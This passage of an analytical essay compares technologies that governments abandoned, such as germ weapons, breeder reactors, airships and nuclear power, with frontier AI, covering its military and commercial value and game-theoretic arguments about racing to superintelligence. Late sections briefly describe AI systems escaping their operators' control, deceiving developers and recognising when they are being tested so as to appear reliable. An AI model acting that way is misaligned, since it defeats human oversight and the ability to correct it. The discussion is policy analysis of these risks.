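The US has revived work on nuclear rockets more than once. Its military secretly worked on one, called Timberwind, from 1987 until the early 1990s. In 2023 NASA joined DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on DRACO, a project to test a nuclear rocket in orbit by 2027. The government cancelled the project in 2025, and a senior DARPA official said cheaper launches had made the engine less worthwhile.

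The example of a Mars expedition in the section on NERVA shows why. The nuclear engine saved 344 tonnes of propellant, which is worth about $3.4 billion if it costs $10,000 to put a kilogram into orbit, but about $0.5 billion if it costs $1,500. The smaller saving may not cover the cost of developing the engine. In March 2026 NASA turned to a different design and announced Space Reactor-1 Freedom, a spacecraft meant to leave for Mars by the end of 2028. Its reactor would generate electricity for ion engines instead of heating hydrogen.

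Russia has gone further with the idea behind Project Pluto. Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, in 2018, and an accident connected with it killed at least five people the following year. In October 2025 Russia's most senior general reported that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, and Putin ordered preparations to deploy it. Russia says it needs a weapon that can get around American missile defences, which implies that ballistic missiles have become a worse substitute. That is doubtful, because Russia has far more warheads than those defences could stop. Prestige is probably part of the reason for the programme. Trump responded that the United States already had a nuclear submarine close to Russia and did not need a missile with such a range.

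### Fast reactors without the breeding

Several countries that gave up large breeders are working on fast reactors again. In Wyoming, TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, is developing a 345 MW sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium, with up to $2 billion from the Department of Energy. The nuclear regulator approved its construction in March 2026. World Nuclear News has since reported that the engineering firm Bechtel is stepping away from a TerraPower project. Japan chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2023 to design a demonstration fast reactor for the 2040s. In Italy, Newcleo has a prototype lead-cooled fast reactor with no nuclear fuel in it.

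Natrium has a very different purpose from earlier fast reactors. It will store heat in molten salt so that it can sell more electricity when prices are high, and it will not breed its own fuel, at least at first. It will use uranium enriched more highly than in ordinary reactors. Russia was the only commercial supplier of this fuel in 2022, and after the invasion of Ukraine TerraPower delayed the plant by at least two years.

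Breeding itself is still hard to justify. France spent most of the 2010s designing ASTRID, a successor to Superphénix, then shelved it in 2019 because uranium was plentiful. Officials said the country would not need such a reactor before the second half of the century.

### Germany and the cost of going back

In most of these cases, governments stuck to their exit while they had a good substitute, and their commitment weakened when the substitute became scarce or expensive. Germany is the main exception. It had counted on Russian gas to back up its wind and solar power, and Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) describes the result as disastrous. If Germany had followed the same pattern as Belgium, it would be reopening reactors.

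In January 2026, Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the country's exit from nuclear power "a serious strategic mistake", according to Foro Nuclear's *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"* (2026). But DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) reports that in March he said reversing it was not possible, adding, "I regret this." His Social Democratic coalition partners oppose a return, so he would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany, with which he refuses to work.

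The state of the plants is the other obstacle. A sponsor that has already stopped faces a cost that a sponsor deciding whether to stop does not. Adding it to the rule from the first section, a government goes back only if

V − S > C + wH + R

where R is the cost of starting again. Suppose V = 10, C = 0.5 and the weighted harm wH = 1. The government stops once the substitute is worth more than 8.5. If restarting costs 3, it will not return until the substitute's value falls below 5.5. Anywhere between those two values, the exit survives even though the same government would not choose it today.

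Reversal was relatively easy for Belgium's two newest reactors because they were still running when the government changed its mind. Germany's reactors are all at some stage of dismantling. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers told Chancellor Merz that restarting the most recently closed ones was technically feasible, and cited a report that up to 14 could return to service. A pro-nuclear association helped produce that report, so its estimate is probably optimistic. Even the managers concede that the operators have no interest in restarting the reactors under current rules (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026).

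Building new reactors looks no easier. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new energy minister rules out return conventional nuclear* quotes the minister, Katherina Reiche, doubting that companies would invest on their own initiative. She was more open to small reactors, but ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reports that experts in her ministry do not think they are ready for the market.

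The cost of returning to an abandoned technology usually rises with time, as workers retire and contractors cut up equipment. Governments can influence that cost, which gives them some control over how long their decisions last. The United States made a return to germ weapons more expensive when it converted the Pine Bluff plant. Belgium is suspending the dismantling of its reactors while it negotiates, which keeps a return affordable even for reactors it may never use again.

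## Whether hazard or uselessness ended the programmes

Belgium's government wants to buy the country's reactors because imported gas has become expensive, not because the reactors have become safer. Reversals like this suggest that governments care a great deal about how useful a technology is, and raise the question of how much its dangers ever mattered. The hazard explanation is that governments abandoned technologies because the technologies could do harm. The uselessness explanation is that the technologies cost too much or did too little.

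### Three tests

Three questions help to show whether hazard or uselessness ended a programme. What did decision-makers say in private? Would the sponsor have kept the technology if it had been safe? Would the sponsor have kept it if it had been as useful as its promoters promised? The last question is limited to the promised usefulness because a sponsor will keep almost anything that is useful enough.

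The rule from the first section shows how the answers can combine. A technology's net advantage is what the sponsor would lose by switching to the substitute, minus the extra cost of continuing:

net advantage = V − S − C

The sponsor stops when the technology's net advantage, before counting harm, is smaller than wH, the harm as the sponsor weighs it. If the net advantage is below zero, the sponsor would stop even if the technology were harmless, and the uselessness explanation is right. If it is between zero and wH, the sponsor stops because of the hazard, but would have kept a sufficiently useful technology with the same hazard.

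In the first section's example of a careless government with a good substitute, the net advantage was 0.5 and the weighted harm was 0.6, so the government stopped. It would have continued if the technology had been safe, or if V had been 10.2 instead of 10. The hazard and uselessness explanations are therefore both true, and there is little point in asking which was the real one. The best evidence for the hazard explanation is a sponsor that gave up a technology that was otherwise well worth keeping.

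Private statements are most informative for the American military programmes, where minutes and memoranda survive. In these, officials mainly discussed what a weapon could do and what else could do the same job. They also discussed the dangers, but had known about most of them for years. The German government, by contrast, made no cost-benefit assessment of its 2011 exit, which would be odd if poor economics had been its reason.

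### The cases side by side

The first table describes each programme at about the time its sponsor gave it up.

| Programme | Military value | Commercial value | Substitute | Cost trend | Visible hazard | Who bore the hazard | Deciding body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Low | None | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Small budget | Epidemics | Civilians, mostly abroad | President |
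| US supersonic airliner | None | Poor | Ordinary jets | Rising | Noise; possible ozone loss | People near airports | Congress |
| Clinch River breeder | None | Poor | Light-water reactors | Rising fast | Spread of nuclear weapons; sodium fires | Mostly other countries | Congress |
| Kalkar breeder | None | Poor | Light-water reactors, coal | Mostly already spent | Reactor accident | Local residents | State government, then federal minister |
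| Superphénix breeder | Little | Ran at a loss | Light-water reactors | High running costs | Sodium leaks | Local residents | Coalition government |
| Monju breeder | None | None | Light-water reactors | Rising | Sodium fire | Local residents | Government |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Low | None | Missiles, submarines | Rising | Radiation | Crews; people near a crash | President |
| Project Pluto | Low | None | Ballistic missiles | More development needed | Radioactive exhaust and crashes | People under its route | Executive |
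| NERVA rocket | None | None | Chemical rockets | More development needed | Radiation from tests | People near the test site | President and Congress |
| British airships | Low | Poor | Aeroplanes, ships | Small after 1930 | R101 crash | Crew and passengers | Cabinet |
| US Navy airships | Falling | None | Flying boats | New ship needed | Losses in storms | Crews | Navy |
| German airships | Low | Fair, with helium | Flying boats from 1939 | Unclear | Hydrogen fire | Crew and passengers | Head of the air force |
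| Space Shuttle | Little after 1986 | Poor | Ordinary rockets, Soyuz | Rising after 2010 | Two lost crews | Crews | President |
| Austrian nuclear power | None | Untested | Hydropower, fossil fuels | Mostly already spent | Reactor accident | Residents | Voters, then parliament |
| Swedish nuclear power | None | High | Limited | Low at first, then rising | Reactor accident | Residents, including Danes | Voters and parliament; later the owners |
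| Italian nuclear power | None | Modest | Imports, oil and gas | Mostly already spent | Reactor accident | Residents | Voters, then government |
| German nuclear power | None | High | Coal, gas, wind, solar | Low running costs | Reactor accident | Residents | Parliament |

The next table gives a verdict on each programme. The answers are judgements, and some of them could reasonably go the other way.

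| Programme | Kept if safe? | Kept if as useful as promised? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Probably not | Probably | Little military use; public anger set the date |
| US supersonic airliner | Probably, as far as prototypes | Probably | Both; neither objection would have won alone |
| Clinch River | No | Probably | Cost |
| Kalkar | Probably | Unclear | Hazard, helped by a weak economic case |
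| Superphénix | Perhaps for some years | Perhaps | An anti-nuclear party closed a reactor that lost money |
| Monju | Perhaps | Probably | Lost trust and the cost of restarting |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Probably not | Yes | Better substitutes |
| Project Pluto | Probably not | Probably | Better substitutes; radiation made testing hard |
| NERVA | No | Yes | No mission left |
| British airships | Perhaps for some years | Probably | The crash shrank the programme and a budget crisis ended it |
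| US Navy airships | Perhaps for some years | Probably | Crashes used up the fleet and flying boats replaced it |
| German airships | Until the war | Not in wartime | Fire stopped passenger service; war ended the rest |
| Space Shuttle | Until about 2020 | Probably for longer | An accident set the date, after one last job |
| Austrian nuclear power | Probably | Unclear | Hazard and party rivalry |
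| Swedish nuclear power | Probably | It was useful, and half the reactors stayed | Hazard set the policy; poor substitutes slowed it |
| Italian nuclear power | Probably | Unclear | Hazard |
| German nuclear power | Yes | It was useful, and closed anyway | Hazard |

Germany's reactors are the best evidence for the hazard explanation, because the government closed them over their danger even though they were profitable. The weapons and rockets fit the uselessness explanation better. In most of the other cases, both hazard and uselessness contributed.

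Who was in danger and who made the decision explain this split better than the size of the danger does. An epidemic could have killed far more people than any reactor accident. But in Austria, Italy and Germany, the people who feared an accident could vote on the policy or on the politicians responsible for it, while germ weapons and Project Pluto mostly threatened foreigners, and officials made the decision with no vote pending. Seventeen programmes, several of them closely related, are too few to prove this explanation.

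### Why the explanations overlap

A hazard can make a technology more expensive by prompting stricter safety rules. The United States never decided to give up nuclear power, but the only reactors it has completed among those begun after 1978 are two at Vogtle in Georgia. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from a research group that studies the future of AI, attributes this to increasingly strict safety regulation, some of which changed while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

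The same study estimates what American nuclear electricity would cost if reactors were as cheap to build as in South Korea. It starts from $150 per megawatt-hour, of which construction accounts for 80%, or $120. South Korean construction costs about a quarter as much, which would cut that part to $30 and the total to $60. On the same basis, coal costs $70 to $160 and gas $40 to $70. The same reactor can therefore look uncompetitive at one construction cost and competitive at another.

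Safety rules do not explain the whole difference, because South Korea also had experienced builders who repeated standard designs. But builders' experience depends on how many plants a country builds. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that nuclear construction costs at first fell by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn. A technology that people fear early on may therefore never become cheap, and a later historian could see the high costs and conclude that it failed for economic reasons.

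A weapon's hazard can itself be a defect, as it was with germ weapons. A general might reject them on practical grounds, because they might infect his own troops, or on moral grounds, because they would kill the enemy's children.

Leaders also like to present a decision that gives up little as a principled one, as Nixon did with germ weapons. One test is whether the leader applied the same principle to something he wanted to keep, and Nixon did not apply his to nerve gas. Ministers may also cite the budget when the real reason was fear, because it sounds more responsible. Sir Philip Sassoon may have done this when he insisted that money alone had ended Britain's airships.

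### Lists of abandoned technologies

Some researchers have collected cases of this kind, often to find out whether anyone could stop AI. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled the longest list. It has about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment after development, though he says many need much more analysis. They include decisions by single countries, joint decisions by several countries, and restraint imposed by outsiders.

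Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes several technologies that states abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. A Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they had considered or begun. Maas finds that some sponsors stopped because they thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political instability or infighting. He attributes only a few cases to treaties, public pressure, international standing or genuine concern about risks.

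Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because technologies that nobody built leave little trace. He adds that people tend to assume a rejected technology would never have worked. This is a useful warning when judging cases in hindsight, but he sometimes overstates restraint in his own list of cases. For example, he attributes the end of nuclear ramjet missiles such as Pluto to risks and treaty commitments, although ballistic missiles had already taken over their role.

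The list also says that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, thought weak batteries were a much more likely cause, and noted that battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. He is probably right, although the short range of electric cars could also have affected their image.

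AI Impacts uses a stricter rule in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for people or organisations that could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the project has investigated.

| Case | Estimated value given up | Main reason |
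|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local protest and reactions to accidents |
| Trials that infect volunteers to test Covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards get the blame for harm but little credit for benefits |

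The project concludes from these cases that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable regulation supports those norms. Scientists seem to have the most influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

*From terminating to transforming* (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) defines phase-outs as interventions to end technologies, substances or practices that people consider harmful. It argues that their pace depends on the available alternatives and on how far the established system has already weakened. Without supporting policies, a phase-out may fail or be reversed, and the paper gives Sweden's nuclear exit as an example.

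A chapter in Koretsky and Stegmaier's *Technologies in Decline* (2023) reviews research on phase-outs for environmental reasons. It covers 868 relevant papers published since 1972, out of 1,097 found in a database search, and classifies each by its title, abstract and keywords. In papers on ozone, human health and climate change, economic benefit was the most common motive besides protecting the environment. Ethics and fairness came up much less often.

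This may not support the uselessness explanation, because the category of economic benefit includes avoiding the costs of nuclear accidents and toxic pollution, which are costs of hazards. The review also counts the reasons scholars wrote about, which may differ from the reasons governments acted on. Phase-outs by definition target things that people consider harmful, so a collection of them cannot show how often harmless technologies end because they are useless.

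### Whether stopping cost the sponsor anything

A case is weak evidence that governments can resist temptation unless the sponsor had a strong incentive to continue and lost something by stopping. Maas required neither for inclusion in the list. AI Impacts requires an incentive, but says it is often unclear who could have captured the value, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt its cases. For example, cooling the planet would benefit the whole world, so no single government gave up trillions of dollars by not trying.

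Most of the programmes in the tables fail this test because their sponsors gave up little of value, and some saved money by stopping. AI Impacts lists biological weapons and airships among 11 groups of plausible cases it has not investigated, but the American germ weapons and British airship programmes would not belong on that list.

Nuclear power is a better example of a useful technology that was abandoned. In 2008 a new Italian government said that leaving nuclear power had cost the country more than €50 billion, or over €2 billion for each year since the referendum. That government wanted to build reactors again, so it had a reason to choose a high figure.

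For the United States, AI Impacts imagines that cheaper reactors replace coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If each megawatt-hour were $20 cheaper, this would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths. If the reactors replaced gas instead, they would save hardly any money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. So even here, the loss from restraint depends heavily on which fuel is used instead of nuclear power.

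Germany clearly gave up something valuable, but its case may not meet the other condition of AI Impacts' rule, that the harm must fall on someone else. The voters who wanted to close the reactors feared for themselves and their families. Their decision shows that a democracy will sacrifice something valuable to protect its own citizens, which is easier than doing so to protect strangers. The closest example of the harder choice is Sweden's closure of the Barsebäck reactors after years of Danish complaints, and even that depended on a deal between Swedish parties.

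### Who decides what is useful

Supporters of the hazard explanation can reply that a technology's usefulness is partly a matter of judgement, and that ministries, armed forces and legislatures can avoid making that judgement for years. Often they looked closely only because a campaign about danger forced them to. Alarm over chemical weapons led to Nixon's review of germ weapons, and environmental campaigners made Congress look properly at the supersonic airliner's economics. On this view, governments ended the programmes because they judged them useless, but they would not have made that judgement without the concern about hazard.

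*The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* (Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser, 2014) supports part of this reply. It argues that a government has to see the problem differently before it will act. Its example is the European Union's ban on traditional light bulbs, which began in 2009 and took full effect in 2012. The bulbs had always wasted energy and were still the most common kind in homes, but officials, campaigners and manufacturers had begun to judge them by their efficiency. Stegmaier and colleagues add, however, that the ban met unusually little resistance, and more efficient bulbs were already on sale.

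The reply is right about timing, and probably about whether some of the reviews would have happened at all, but it is less convincing about their results. Nixon kept nerve gas, although it had caused more alarm than biological weapons, and Reagan ordered a new Space Shuttle after the Challenger disaster. If alarm about a hazard had determined the reviews' results as well as their timing, these programmes should have been among the first to end.

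But the nerve gas decision also shows that the outcome depends heavily on who judges the weapons, because Nixon relied on the military's opinion of its own.

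## Whether frontier AI has low value or available substitutes

Most earlier programmes were easy to give up because their sponsors had little need for them. The officials who reviewed germ weapons in 1969, for example, could not find a military task that required them. Frontier AI does not have this weakness, because officials in 2026 have found many uses for it, and so have customers who pay for it themselves. A sponsor might still give it up after finding a good substitute, or after deciding that an AI system powerful enough to win a war would be too hard to control to be worth owning.

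### Military value

American defence officials describe uses of frontier AI that range from office work to targeting. Free Press Journal's *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (2026) lists planning, logistics, administration and mission operations as uses of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). Frontier models also run inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that more than 100,000 personnel use to analyse data (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Newer projects include a trial in which AI manages sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026) and a tool intended to give commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026).

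These figures show that people use the models, but not how much the models improve their work. Some of the use is compulsory. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who refuses to see staff unless they have run their work through AI at least once. Another official warned the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey." The nuclear-powered aircraft program also kept thousands of people busy, even though the military had no requirement for the aircraft. But that aircraft never flew on nuclear power, whereas these models already do work that staff would otherwise do themselves.

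### Commercial value

The American supersonic airliner depended on public money because private firms did not expect to sell enough planes. Frontier AI, by contrast, has a market. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, although many pay nothing.

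Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so its revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs. Revenue from Concorde covered less than half of the manufacturers' production costs, even excluding development.

Forecasts of AI's future value are much shakier. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, less than 0.5% of the lower figure. That comparison understates AI's value, since other companies sell AI too and customers may gain more than they pay. But official forecasts for a new technology can be much too high, as when French officials expected 540 commercial breeder reactors by 2000. Even if the AI forecasts are also much too high, a sponsor would still lose a lot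 by stopping.

### Possible substitutes

A sponsor can replace one company's model with another's fairly easily. The Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic broke down because the company wanted to bar certain uses of its models in mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes" and declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven had switched months earlier.

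But the replacements were also frontier models, so the Pentagon had changed suppliers without giving up the technology. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake, because that model might have fallen behind the frontier and left troops in a "suboptimal" position.

Switching to weaker tools would be a bigger sacrifice. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a personal subscription to Claude, Anthropic's model, produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and the difference reflects access as much as the model, because GenAI.mil did not let the official connect the model to an inbox or build agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own).

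If that experience is typical, a sponsor that kept frontier models but barred agents would lose much of the benefit. Agents are also harder to supervise, because nobody approves each step. That independence makes them both more dangerous and more useful, whereas the property that made germ weapons dangerous also made them less useful.

Some researchers would keep powerful AI but make it narrower. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, argues that the United States should build "Tool AI" for industry, science, education, healthcare and defence, instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most cognitive work as well as people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good example of a narrow tool. But the armed forces have been moving the other way. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that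 Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data. This suggests that users value having one system for many tasks, though it doesn't prove that narrow AI could not do the work.

| Substitute | What it could still do | What the sponsor would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's frontier model | Nearly everything | Little, after some months of moving systems |
| A frontier model without agents | Drafting, searching and analysis on request | Much of the time saved on long tasks |
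| An older model with longer testing | Most present work | The latest improvements, and perhaps parity with a rival |
| Narrow systems | Single tasks, such as analysing images | Work that combines tasks or that nobody foresaw |

A cautious government would probably find an older model the easiest of these substitutes to accept, but the older model's value depends on what rivals do. Suppose a frontier model is worth 10 to a state and last year's is worth 8. The state loses 2 by switching to the older one. If a rival keeps the newer model and the resulting disadvantage is worth another 5, the state loses 7. Breeder reactors did not create this problem, because a light-water reactor produced just as much electricity after another country built a breeder.

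### What would correspond to cheap uranium

Breeder reactors failed economically because uranium stayed cheap, which kept ordinary ones good enough. The closest equivalent for AI would be if more computing power stopped producing better models. Last year's model would then be nearly as good as this year's, and sponsors would have little reason to pay for a larger one.

Current data do not show that frontier AI has low value or available substitutes. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The models have also kept improving. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring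 2025.

Demand for frontier AI could fall short of its sponsors' expectations, as demand for nuclear power did, but it is a long way from stalling. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also make the frontier less worth paying for. If a free model is almost as good as the leading one, being ahead brings little advantage. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the best open-weight model in December 2026. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading American ones.

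Open-weight models are an imperfect equivalent of cheap uranium because they are the same kind of technology a sponsor would be giving up, whereas uranium fuelled a different kind of reactor. If these models catch up with the frontier, a government may have less reason to pay for a lead, but it will also find it harder to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware.

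### The argument that racing defeats itself

The comparison with germ weapons is strongest for superintelligence, which nobody yet has, and for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions of people who want to race to superintelligence and argues that those assumptions make racing a mistake.

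The case for racing depends on superintelligence giving its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that this requires a very rapid leap in ability. If progress is gradual, rivals can develop their own systems and keep up, or interfere before the leader gets too far ahead. But a rapid leap would make the owner more likely to lose control of the system, because there would be hardly any time to work out how to control it. Losing control would be more harmful too, because a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's.

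They also warn that a rival that expected to lose might attack the data centres before the project finished, and that the lead would disappear if spies could steal the results. Even a system that its owners could control would give a few people enormous power over their own country, which conflicts with the race's aim of protecting democracy.

The National Security Council's staff thought germ weapons had little military use partly because nobody could confine their effects. Katzke and Futerman's argument about superintelligence is clearly similar, though they don't make the comparison themselves. Tegmark makes a blunter version, calling a race to AGI a "suicide race" driven by a false hope of controlling it.

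An invented set of payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* shows why restraint might be possible. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice only if the rival is likely to race too. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, then

value of holding back = 10q

value of racing = 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

Holding back is better when q is more than 1/9, so a state needs only about 11% confidence that its rival will hold back too. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. If that payoff were only 3, the state would need more than 50% confidence.

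### What the critics dispute

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the research organisation RAND, do not assume that the danger outweighs the prize. In their model, two states each choose whether to develop AGI carefully or quickly. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either rushes, both suffer a harm of c. A careful state facing a hasty one has a chance x of getting there first. Rushing is always the better choice for each state if

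(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. A state then gains an extra 2 by rushing while the other is careful. If the harm is less than 2, both states rush, although both would be better off if neither did. If the harm is more than 2, each state will be careful as long as it trusts the other to be.

A second version of the model includes what states earn before anyone develops AGI. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when careful development brings good returns during this period and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Today's large revenues could therefore support restraint as well as undermine it, but they would support it only if companies could earn about as much without rushing.

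Supporters of restraint reply that even a low risk of catastrophe is enough to justify pausing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, considers a state whose rival has paused and compares building superintelligence with pausing too. If catastrophe is D times as bad as winning is good, building is the worse choice once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + D). This threshold is 50% if D is 1, 10% if D is 9, and 1% if D is 99. One reader objected that a leader might also expect superintelligence to make people live much longer, and so have a personal reason to take the risk.

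The model by Roussel and colleagues shows how much harder it is for a state to stop alone than with its rival. In a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states, each will pause alongside the other if it thinks catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, that ratio must be at least about 8.9. If winning brings only 70% as much advantage, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. These figures assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and use the model's lower setting for technological uncertainty. The model also assumes that one state safely wins later after a pause, which makes pausing look like a smaller sacrifice than permanently giving up superintelligence would be.

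The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger, arguing in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might attack before the United States finished, and that an American government might not care enough about safety to give up any of its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, which would shrink the lead.

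Aschenbrenner's argument is nonetheless hard to dismiss, because an example in *The Manhattan Trap* supports part of it. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States does not. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on American restraint making a Chinese project much less likely, which is a claim about China's behaviour rather than about whether anyone can control superintelligence.

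The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. If he is right, both the main reason for racing and the argument that racing defeats itself become weaker, because both assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Governments could still want better AI for more ordinary reasons. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged in 2024 that most American policymakers wanted a general technological lead over China, not a race to superintelligence. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but Military AI (2026) reports that the Pentagon said the office's mission had not changed.

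In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the United States more resilient to whatever happens, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Greater resilience could reduce the harm from a rival's success, but it would not help much if anyone lost control of a superintelligence.

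### Whether leaders would believe it in time

The United States gave up germ weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, largely because it had little use for them, and the Soviet Union signed the convention while expanding its programme. Abraham and colleagues cite the convention as a case in which recognising a shared danger led rivals to restrain themselves, but this history is better evidence that a state will give up a weapon it does not need.

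Nixon's advisers also did not have to persuade anyone that disease spreads, whereas the risk of losing control of AI is much more contested. Rendall and colleagues take that risk seriously, and cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They quote Fearon, who asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that nobody can currently conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, which is fair, but a president would still not know how large the probability is.

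Assessments of current models are more reassuring. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR, an independent evaluator, tentatively agreed in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, which may change. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also considers current models low-risk, but personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

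If models' limited ability keeps the risk low, the best evidence of danger may arrive only as models become more capable, when they will also be worth more. Suppose a leader counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and the benefit of continuing as 1. A 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify stopping. If the benefit grows to 10, the leader must believe the chance is at least 10%. Warnings therefore have to become more convincing as the benefits grow.

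A misaligned system could also hide its misalignment. Rendall and colleagues note that a superintelligence with its own goals would have reason to deceive its developers, and that current models can often detect when someone is testing them. They worry that apparent success will make governments complacent. Unlike germ weapons, which looked unreliable to commanders in advance, a misaligned AI might look reliable until somebody gave it too much power.

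More hopefully, control problems may appear early, as ordinary defects. A commander would not want a targeting agent that sometimes ignored instructions, whatever he thought about extinction risk. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that it already objects to software whose use it cannot fully control, although in that case the limits came from a contract rather than a defect. Such defects might persuade a military to stop using agents for some tasks. But developers have a strong incentive to fix the failures that customers notice, and those fixes could make the models more attractive while leaving unnoticed failures in place.

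Leaders are divided over frontier AI. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall and colleagues. But in September 2026, heads of state called for control of frontier models in a joint statement recorded by the institute that Tegmark leads. Even leaders who believe the warnings may race. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

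### How a review could change the judgement

The armed forces can change their judgement of a technology's military value, as General Wheeler partly did about germ weapons during Nixon's review. A similar review of frontier AI could examine whether agents still save time after staff have checked their work, and which tasks need the newest model. Outsiders would currently find it hard to judge the findings. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the Pentagon to publish more about the renamed office, as it did under the old name.

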